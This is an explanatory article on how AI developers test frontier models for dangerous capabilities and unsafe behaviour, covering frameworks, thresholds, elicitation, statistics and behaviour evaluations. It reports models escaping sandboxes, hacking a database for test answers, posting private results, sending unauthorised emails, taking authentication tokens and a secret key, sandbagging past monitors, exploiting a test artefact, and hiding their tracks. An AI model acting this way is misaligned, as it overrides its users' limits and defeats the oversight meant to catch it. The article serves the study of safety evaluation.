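# How AI developers review the safety of their own frontier models and prepare tests for AGI-level capabilities

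## What does a safety review of a frontier model examine, and when?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In a safety review before release, the developer tests what the model can do, how it tends to act and whether the protections around it work, and then decides whether to go ahead. The best-known reviews come from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Each company's own staff largely design the tests, run them and interpret the scores, although outside testers sometimes take part.

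A developer sets the rules for its reviews in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. It reports the results for a particular model in a system card, which it publishes with the model and which describes the tests and safeguards. Readers need both documents to check whether the developer kept its commitments.

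METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's equivalent on 17 May 2024. Twelve companies had published such a policy by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their first versions. As far as the public record shows, the versions in force in December 2026 are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier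 Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's is the oldest and probably the next to be replaced. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

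A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. Testers might give the model a copy of an ordinary company's network, with weak passwords and out-of-date software, and watch whether it finds a way in. The model's inclinations don't matter much here, since the main worry is that a person would use the ability. In August 2026 OpenAI said of Astra, a model still in development, that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at that level could find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

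A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do. It matters most for agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an evaluation might check whether an agent asked to arrange a meeting sends messages in the user's name that she never approved. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic saw similar behaviour in its model Claude Opus 4.6. In rare instances the model sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and during an internal pilot it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the digital keys that open accounts and services.

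Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a capable model: refusals, input and output filters, monitoring, and security against theft. In a common test, a user poses as a chemistry teacher and spreads a request for help making a nerve agent over a dozen innocent-looking questions. If the filters work, the user gets nothing useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find a way past the filters.

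A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the other two, partly because the tests often use different versions of the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers often measure capability on "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version. A score on such a variant doesn't show how the public version will act or how well the removed filters work. A low capability score is the most reassuring single result, because a model that cannot break into a network won't do so by request, by accident or on its own initiative. But the score is reassuring only if the model tried. If it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its behaviour has made the capability score too low.

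Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that how capable a model is and how it behaves are separate questions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails, had cheated on a cybersecurity test. Transformer reports that they escaped from the test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. OpenAI says that Astra, the model it suspected a few weeks later of Critical capability, took no part in the break-in. Astra may never have had the same opportunity, so its absence is not evidence that it behaves well. Its strong scores on hacking tests also did not mean that it was inclined to hack.

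Safeguards can also fail separately. In the case of the unauthorised emails, no user had asked for anything harmful, so a filter for questions about weapons would not have helped. Even an excellent filter doesn't help if it is switched off. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that testing the filters themselves would not have revealed, so someone also has to check that they are running. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, while loss of control over a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back.

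A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe enough therefore needs evidence of all three kinds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines them in its argument on misalignment, meaning conduct or goals that depart from what the developer intended. The report starts with capability, arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then makes claims about behaviour, for instance that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is very unlikely. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage if those judgements were wrong. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its measures would mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" for undetected, pervasive misalignment. The safeguards are thus weakest in the case where the behaviour tests have failed most badly, so the claims are not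 independent of each other.

Developers' frameworks formally covered capabilities and safeguards before they covered behaviour. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for a Capabilities Report, on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the protections work, but no equivalent report on behaviour. OpenAI listed sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", areas for which it was still developing tests. METR found in late 2025 that companies' policies most commonly covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and that only some covered models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a change that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. By November 2026, the company was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and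 for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### From training to release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Other developers follow much the same sequence under different names. Astra is a useful example because OpenAI disclosed its concerns about the model well before release.

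A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and at this stage it takes no actions in the world. During reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Many of these tasks involve tools and code, so the model is already acting as an agent during training and can do damage before any customer uses it.

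The review at this stage looks at behaviour and containment. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with limited privileges. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. To test the containment, it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Much of that reasoning is visible in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A model that writes there that it plans to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it.

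Developers also have to assess capability before training ends. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the higher Critical level must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For this reason, OpenAI responded to the finding about Astra by immediately pausing activities with the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, even though it called the finding preliminary and had not formally classified Astra as Critical. Later that month, some of Astra's training and evaluations had met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting for better-secured environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

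Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. OpenAI employees can at this stage connect a model to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's summary of the company's account, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A sandbox gives less protection because the model is meant to do practical work, so the review gives more weight to the model's behaviour, its permissions and live monitoring. OpenAI watches for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment and monitors how its staff use them.

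An unreleased model needs safety review because it can cause harm even when no customer can reach it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one such model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such cases resemble a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't even passengers. A slower risk is that a faulty or hostile internal model could damage its successors without ever escaping, because internal models write much of the code that companies use to build their next models. But internal use also produces evidence that artificial tests may miss, such as Anthropic's observation about authentication tokens, which came from an internal pilot.

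Before external deployment, a safety review also covers the refusals and filters that face the public, since strangers, some of them malicious, will be using the model. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reads the capability and safeguard reports and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership decides. For Astra, OpenAI also committed to having government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. A review can lead a developer to hold back a model, as OpenAI did with a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

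The twelve policies that METR compared typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Nine included conditions for halting a deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development, so an outsider can't assume that a bad result during training would stop development at every company.

### The model at hand and the next one

All of these reviews cover existing models. Developers need months to build the safeguards for the next model and the tests that would show whether it needs them, and they get no pause for this work unless they impose one on themselves. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations had to keep up. A review can therefore go out of date even when no one has announced a new generation of models.

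One Anthropic project gives an idea of how long new tests take to prepare. On 19 February 2026, the company set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters that would match or exceed the combined findings of its bug bounty participants. It was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem. Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. Although the project finished early, it took seven and a half months to produce a better way of testing one family of safeguards. Similarly, Astra's workloads were paused because the finding about capability arrived before the secured environments were ready.

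Developers can act on what they expect instead of what they have measured, as Anthropic did in November 2026. A company meets Anthropic's AI research threshold when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus predicts how Anthropic's research as a whole will develop.

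That seems right, but the two statements rest on different kinds of evidence. An outside tester with access to Mythos 5.2 could in principle repeat the measurements behind the system card, but the declaration in the prospectus concerns future models that nobody can test yet, so it is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Waiting until a finished model crosses the threshold would remove that weakness, but the developer would lose the months it needs to prepare safeguards.

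Tests are hardest to prepare for the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. If no model has an ability yet, the developer has to write the test for it without being able to try the test on a model that has the ability.

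## How do developers decide that a model has reached a dangerous capability?

Developers cannot safely test whether a model would help someone build a working biological weapon, so they write a description of the ability they fear, test the model on safer tasks that need similar skills, and judge from the scores whether it fits the description. OpenAI lays out this procedure in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It still used that version's thresholds when it classified Astra in September 2026, although it had already begun to rewrite the document.

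### What counts as dangerous

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability and see a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people couldn't already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. Because the capability must be measurable, OpenAI can stop tracking a danger that is hard to study. In 2025, it moved nuclear weapons to its research categories, which it watches less closely, noting that nobody can study these weapons fully without classified information.

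Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A High model would significantly worsen an existing danger, while a Critical model would create a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole production process itself if someone connected it to laboratory equipment.

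In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

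OpenAI judges whether a model counts as High in biology by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021, not with what rival companies offer today. A model can therefore count as High even if people could already get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons, between helping people make known weapons (CB-1) and helping them make novel ones (CB-2). Helping a beginner follow an established method takes different skills from helping an expert invent a weapon, so a model could reach CB-1 long before CB-2, and developers need different tests for each.

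Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for the threats that need its strictest governance and mitigation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, so the two companies don't agree on which dangers need a threshold.

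Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold for its early-warning tests. A model that scores this high might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but not yet critical (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

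A model that reaches OpenAI's preset scores may already have reached a dangerous capability level, so these scores leave less time to prepare than an alert threshold does. The company tries to make up for this by starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before making any formal decision.

### From a score to a decision

Before releasing any model covered by its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests that it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability level being tested for.

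For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four biology tests of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. OpenAI uses these tests because it thinks that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, including the tacit knowledge that experienced researchers rarely write down. For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score needed to beat 80% of the experts who took the test. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

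| Test for the High level | What the model has to do | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick every true statement about a laboratory scenario | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix an error in a published procedure | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
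| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High. Whether Astra reached the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the scores work out to 38 correct answers and 16 questions that Astra refused or didn't fully answer. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold, so it would have had to know at least 10 of those 16. That is plausible for a model this strong, but nobody measured how many it knew.

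SecureBio, a non-profit that tested a pre-release version of Astra, instead excludes refused questions from the calculation. Its virology result was 57.8%, somewhat below OpenAI's adjusted figure but far above the threshold.

OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests are saturated, meaning the best models already score about as high as the test allows. A saturated test can't show whether the next model is better. OpenAI is considering retiring both.

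Thresholds are harder to set for the Critical level. In one of the new tests, a model has to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells through 35 mammalian versions of the protein ACE2. The researchers hadn't published their results, so a model couldn't have memorised them. OpenAI says it was difficult to choose a threshold, and it settled on a preliminary score of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, and a helpful-only version scored 0.45. Astra also fell short on the other three Critical tests, so OpenAI left it at High in biology. A somewhat different threshold wouldn't have changed the result on the coronavirus test. The choice matters more on another test, which concerns the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, because Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

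Tests can also fail in ways that a score doesn't reveal. OpenAI has retired a test in which a model had to choose which of five protein designs would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts of the runs.

OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on automated scores alone. It compiles them in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and sends the report to an internal safety group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive, in which experts might attack the model's weak points or supervise it on a long task, outside testers might repeat the measurements, or researchers might run a laboratory study with real participants. The framework calls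 for "holistic judgment" on all of this evidence. This lets OpenAI discount a broken test, but it also lets the company explain away an unwelcome result, and an outsider who sees only the published scores can't easily tell which has happened.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A capability score also depends on how hard testers try to draw out the model's full ability, an effort called elicitation. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Its testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffold (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps). If OpenAI planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its testers would also need to train the model further, because an attacker could do so.

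A helpful-only version of a model, which rarely refuses requests, doesn't always score higher than the ordinary version. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible if the aim is to measure the best the model can do.

The length of a test can also change its result. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a web browser for the first time, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

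OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may later get more out of it with a better scaffold or prompt, or by trying for longer. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is also hard to rule out. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who can't overcome sandbagging should use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would score without it, but they can only do this if they know the model is sandbagging.

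### Why developers "cannot rule out" a capability

Even with excellent elicitation, testers can run a model only a limited number of times. If a model tries to break into a system 30 times and fails every time, its true success rate could still be about 10%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If *n* attempts all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ. Since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3. Thirty failures therefore give a limit of about 10%, and 300 give a limit of about 1%.

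A success rate of 10% would matter a great deal because attackers can try again, and twenty attempts would give them an 88% chance of at least one success. The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and equally difficult, and it accounts only for failures caused by bad luck. If the testers gave the model poor tools, even 3,000 failures would not show that it would fail with better ones.

Real evaluations often have far fewer than 30 attempts at the hardest tasks. The security company Irregular gave Astra seven challenges from its Elite category, and Astra solved none. The shortcut is too crude for so few attempts, but an exact calculation that treats each challenge as one independent attempt still allows a success rate of up to 35% on tasks of that kind.

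Showing that a model has a capability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but each failure is only weak evidence that it can't. A test also can't rule out a capability if the model gets nearly everything right, because the score then puts no upper limit on the model's ability. OpenAI retired the two automated tests it had used to assess the High level in cybersecurity because they had become saturated in this way.

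Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" is a weak statement, because no finite number of tests can rule anything out completely. The public learns something from it only if the developer explains why the possibility was serious enough to mention. Developers also respond to this doubt differently. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, while Anthropic, also unsure about Mythos 5.2's AI research abilities, kept to its judgement that the model had not met the threshold.

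### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI based its "cannot rule out" statement of 7 August 2026 on evaluations that were only a few days old, and had reached its conclusion the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It published no scores at that point, but cited strong preliminary results and expert assessments. It said it had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

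On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, its first model at that level. The company had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card, published two days later, describe three main kinds of evidence.

The first came from automated tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. But the vulnerabilities were public, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different historical flaw and broke in with that. OpenAI then built a new version with 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still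 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two zero-days. The zero-days are much better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have remembered flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's own experts then tested whether Astra could attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an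 ordinary user's account to full control.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

That last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's, since the definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems. Differences in elicitation might explain it, as OpenAI's experts gave Astra a great deal of time and many assistants. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". Either way, OpenAI's experts demonstrated full attacks on one browser and one operating system, whereas the definition requires "many" critical systems. The published evidence shows convincingly that Astra can find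 and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software by itself. It is less clear that it can do so across many such systems, and OpenAI had to use its judgement to extrapolate from the demonstrated attacks.

This was probably unavoidable, because OpenAI never specified how many systems count as "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called version 2's structure more sensible than the first version's but had raised concerns about its thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. In Astra's case, OpenAI chose the cautious reading, and the vague wording did no obvious harm. But a developer under more commercial pressure could argue that two systems are not many. Outsiders also can't fully check the finding, because OpenAI has withheld the product names and attack details while the makers repair the flaws.

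### Test scores and real laboratories

A working attack on the official release of a browser is very close to the harm described in the cybersecurity threshold. The biology tests are further from the harm in the biology threshold, because they show that a model can answer questions about laboratory work, while the High level concerns whether a novice could do that work with the model's help.

Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, in a randomised trial published in February 2026. The 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, so at face value the models didn't help.

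The trial used models from mid-2025. In June 2025 OpenAI was already preparing safeguards because its models were approaching the High level in biology. Test results suggested that a model might soon give novices meaningful help, but the trial with real novices couldn't detect any on its main measure. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on written laboratory questions as proof of a real-world effect.

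But the trial can't show that AI gave no help. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, so, as with the 30 failed break-ins, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. At the favourable end, AI help would have doubled the completion rate.

The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Astra achieved the highest score on virology troubleshooting that SecureBio had seen. On a task that involved rebuilding published biological AI models without help, a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were also the first models to produce usable protein designs within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power. On two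 other biology tests, Astra did slightly or clearly worse than its predecessor. Still, a novice who hands a whole task to an agent gets a different kind of help than a novice who asks questions and then tries to follow the answers.

A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse. By the time Hong and colleagues published theirs, the models in it were more than six months old. An automated test is fast enough to cover a model that a company is about to release, but what it measures is less relevant than what a laboratory trial measures. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in the Astra system card, where it calls the High classification in biology precautionary and says further laboratory studies might change it.

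## How do developers test whether a model behaves safely?

Safe behaviour is harder to establish than a capability. One successful break-in proves that a model can break into a system, but to judge whether it behaves safely, testers need to know how often, and in which situations, it misbehaves without being asked to. They can't watch the model in every situation it will meet after release, so they invent situations, replay old ones, read records of their colleagues' use of the model and sometimes examine its internal activity.

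### Simulated scenarios

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the work of inventing test situations. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model then simulates everything the tested model interacts with, including the user, the tools and their outputs. If the tested model opens a file, for example, the auditor makes up the contents. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other behaviours. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that an independent non-profit now develops it.

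Petri is useful for examining many behaviours at once. Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025 to measure a single behaviour closely. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios that might provoke it, runs them, and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is.

Both tools use models to grade models, and a grader might favour models related to it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, used graders from several companies. According to *Petri*, an online summary of the method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran 362 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored the transcripts. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, reports that the older Claude Haiku 4.5 rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them. The bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for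 Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so favouritism looks like a small problem with the newer models. However, averaging the scores won't correct for a problem that all the graders overlook.

OpenAI built its own scenarios to test GPT-6 Astra. For one, OpenAI took the hardest exercises from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and planted a honeypot, a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. The results below come from OpenAI's system card, which compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards applied to the public versions.

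| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command as unsafe | Retrying it or working around the block | 5% | 0% |
| The work environment shows a warning or denies access | Looking for another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise with a honeypot nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
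| A message board urges the model to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | Unauthorised purchases, leaked data and similar harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have trained on them, which makes the improvement more believable. The honeypot test, which OpenAI designed after the break-in at Hugging Face, covers only two planted services. The company warns that a result of zero on it is little evidence of how the model behaves on other tasks. Tests based on past accidents are useful, but developers can only write a seed for a failure that someone has already imagined or experienced.

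### Past conversations and internal records

Invented scenarios also can't be used to estimate how common a failure will be, because testers choose them for being difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's alternative. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If 5 in 100,000 replies contain a certain kind, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release and can later check that forecast against the actual rate.

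The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the real rates. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused problems before.

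Simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replays, which gave the better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. The replays did better for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. In a safety review, developers most need help forecasting the larger changes, though they don't know in advance which rates will change that much.

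The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the gap to differences between the replay and the real ChatGPT, such as tools that respond differently. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment.

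The ChatGPT study left out business customers and coding agents, whose mistakes can do more damage. To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It couldn't run Astra on the company's systems as they had been weeks or months earlier, so another model simulated the tools. A judge model comparing a replay with the original picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, while a perfect imitation would score 50%.

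A monitor then rated Astra's conduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI counted 34 flags at this level for Astra and 73 for Sol, and none at level 4, which is for conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor judged misconduct by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information than Sol's, so the monitor could have missed some of Astra's misconduct.

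Developers can also study records of how their staff actually use a model, without simulating anything. A monitor flags suspicious cases, and researchers investigate them. Anthropic found this way that Claude Opus 4.6 had collected authentication tokens. The evidence is realistic because it comes from real events, but any harm has already happened by the time researchers review it. Staff at an AI company also make unusual requests, so their records may not show how the model would behave with other users. OpenAI treats even its replays of internal work mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

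### Inspecting the model's internal activity

A model computes its answers using long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them. They might collect examples in which the model lies and examples in which it tells the truth, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe still works on new examples, they can use it to look for lies that are hard to detect from the text alone.

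Developers can also change an internal pattern while the model is running and observe how its behaviour changes. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognition of a test, and the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the patterns directly, but it is not conclusive, since suppressing a pattern can disturb other parts of the model's processing.

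Inspecting a model's internals is useful in a safety review because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and training it requires reliable examples. Examples of a model lying on instruction are easy to collect, but the most important ones, in which it lies without being told to, are rare. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating in case chains of thought become less informative.

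### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Some of the worst behaviour is also the rarest. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) reports that in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model escaped a sandbox and covered its tracks in less than 0.001% of cases.

Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 episodes, where an episode is one complete conversation or task. If a developer runs 1,000 tests, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%. If people then use the model for ten million episodes a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

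*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to test models with far fewer test prompts. A prompt that gets a safe reply once might get a harmful one on another try, so every prompt has some probability of producing a harmful reply, called its elicitation probability. A language model assigns a probability to any text it could write, so researchers can calculate this probability for a specific harmful reply without having to see the model produce it, even if the probability is one in a billion. For broader categories of behaviour, they have to estimate it by running the same prompt many times.

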